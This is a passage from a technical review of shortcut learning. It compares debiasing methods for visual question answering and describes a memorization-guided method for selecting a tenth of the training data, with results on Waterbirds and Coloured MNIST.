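LMH gained 10 points on VQA-CP and SSL gained 16, but both lowered the average over the nine cues. LMH gained one point on the cue it targets, but lost three on the combination of keyword and object and eight on the ordinary test. A variant of LMH that targets the whole question did slightly better than UpDown on keywords and worse on question types.

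Si and colleagues give two reasons for the large gains on VQA-CP. The answer frequencies for each question type are almost reversed between training and testing, so a method can gain by avoiding the common training answers. VQA-CP also has no validation set, so researchers tend to choose the final version of a model by its test score. On VQA-VS, SSL beat UpDown by 0.2 points when Si and colleagues chose models by test score, but lost by 1.2 points when they used ordinary validation data.

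LXMERT led on all nine test sets without any debiasing method. Si and colleagues attribute this to its better representations of images and text. It was also the most accurate model on the ordinary test, but its score fell by an average of 18.5 points when the answers were rare. As with Dancette and colleagues' counterexamples, shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

### Choosing a tenth of the training data

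Some recent methods leave the training procedure alone and select better examples. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, do this without being told what the cue is:

1. They train a model and repeatedly give more weight to the examples it finds easy, so that it learns the cue.
2. They freeze this model and train a second one to correct it, which pushes the second model towards other features.
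3. They keep examples that the first model found hard, since many of these are exceptions to the cue.
4. They fill the remaining places with examples that follow the cue, chosen by how hard the second model found them.

An ordinary network then trains on the selected tenth of the data. The table shows its average accuracy and its accuracy on the group of test images where it does worst, usually those that conflict with the cue. The method in the third row makes the groups more equal by using labels that identify the exceptions.

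| Training data | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Coloured MNIST, worst group | Coloured MNIST, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.2% | 98.0% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| A random tenth | 62.2% | 96.7% | 1.8% | 24.8% |
| A tenth balanced with group labels | 92.7% | 93.7% | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's tenth | 91.9% | 92.8% | 83.4% | 91.8% |

In this version of Coloured MNIST, colour follows the label in 99.5% of the training images. Exceptions make up about 0.5% of both the full dataset and the random tenth, but the full dataset has ten times as many. Accuracy on the worst group was 57% with the full dataset and 2% with the random tenth. The selected tenth, which can contain a larger share of exceptions than the full dataset but not a larger number, reached 83%. Both the number of exceptions and their share evidently matter.

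The selected tenth of the data was also far from balanced. Even if it included every exception, exceptions would make up only 5% of it. Eulig and colleagues found a similarly large effect when exceptions made up 5% of the data.

The selection lowers average accuracy when the test data still follow the cue. On Waterbirds, the average fell by 5 points compared with training on all the data. On MetaShift, another set of photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, while the average fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

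The method also assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the intended feature. This is reasonable for colour and digit shape, but examples in a reasoning benchmark can be hard simply because they require many steps. The first model might fail on these examples whether or not they conflict with a cue, and the selection would then favour multi-step questions as well as those that conflict with a cue.
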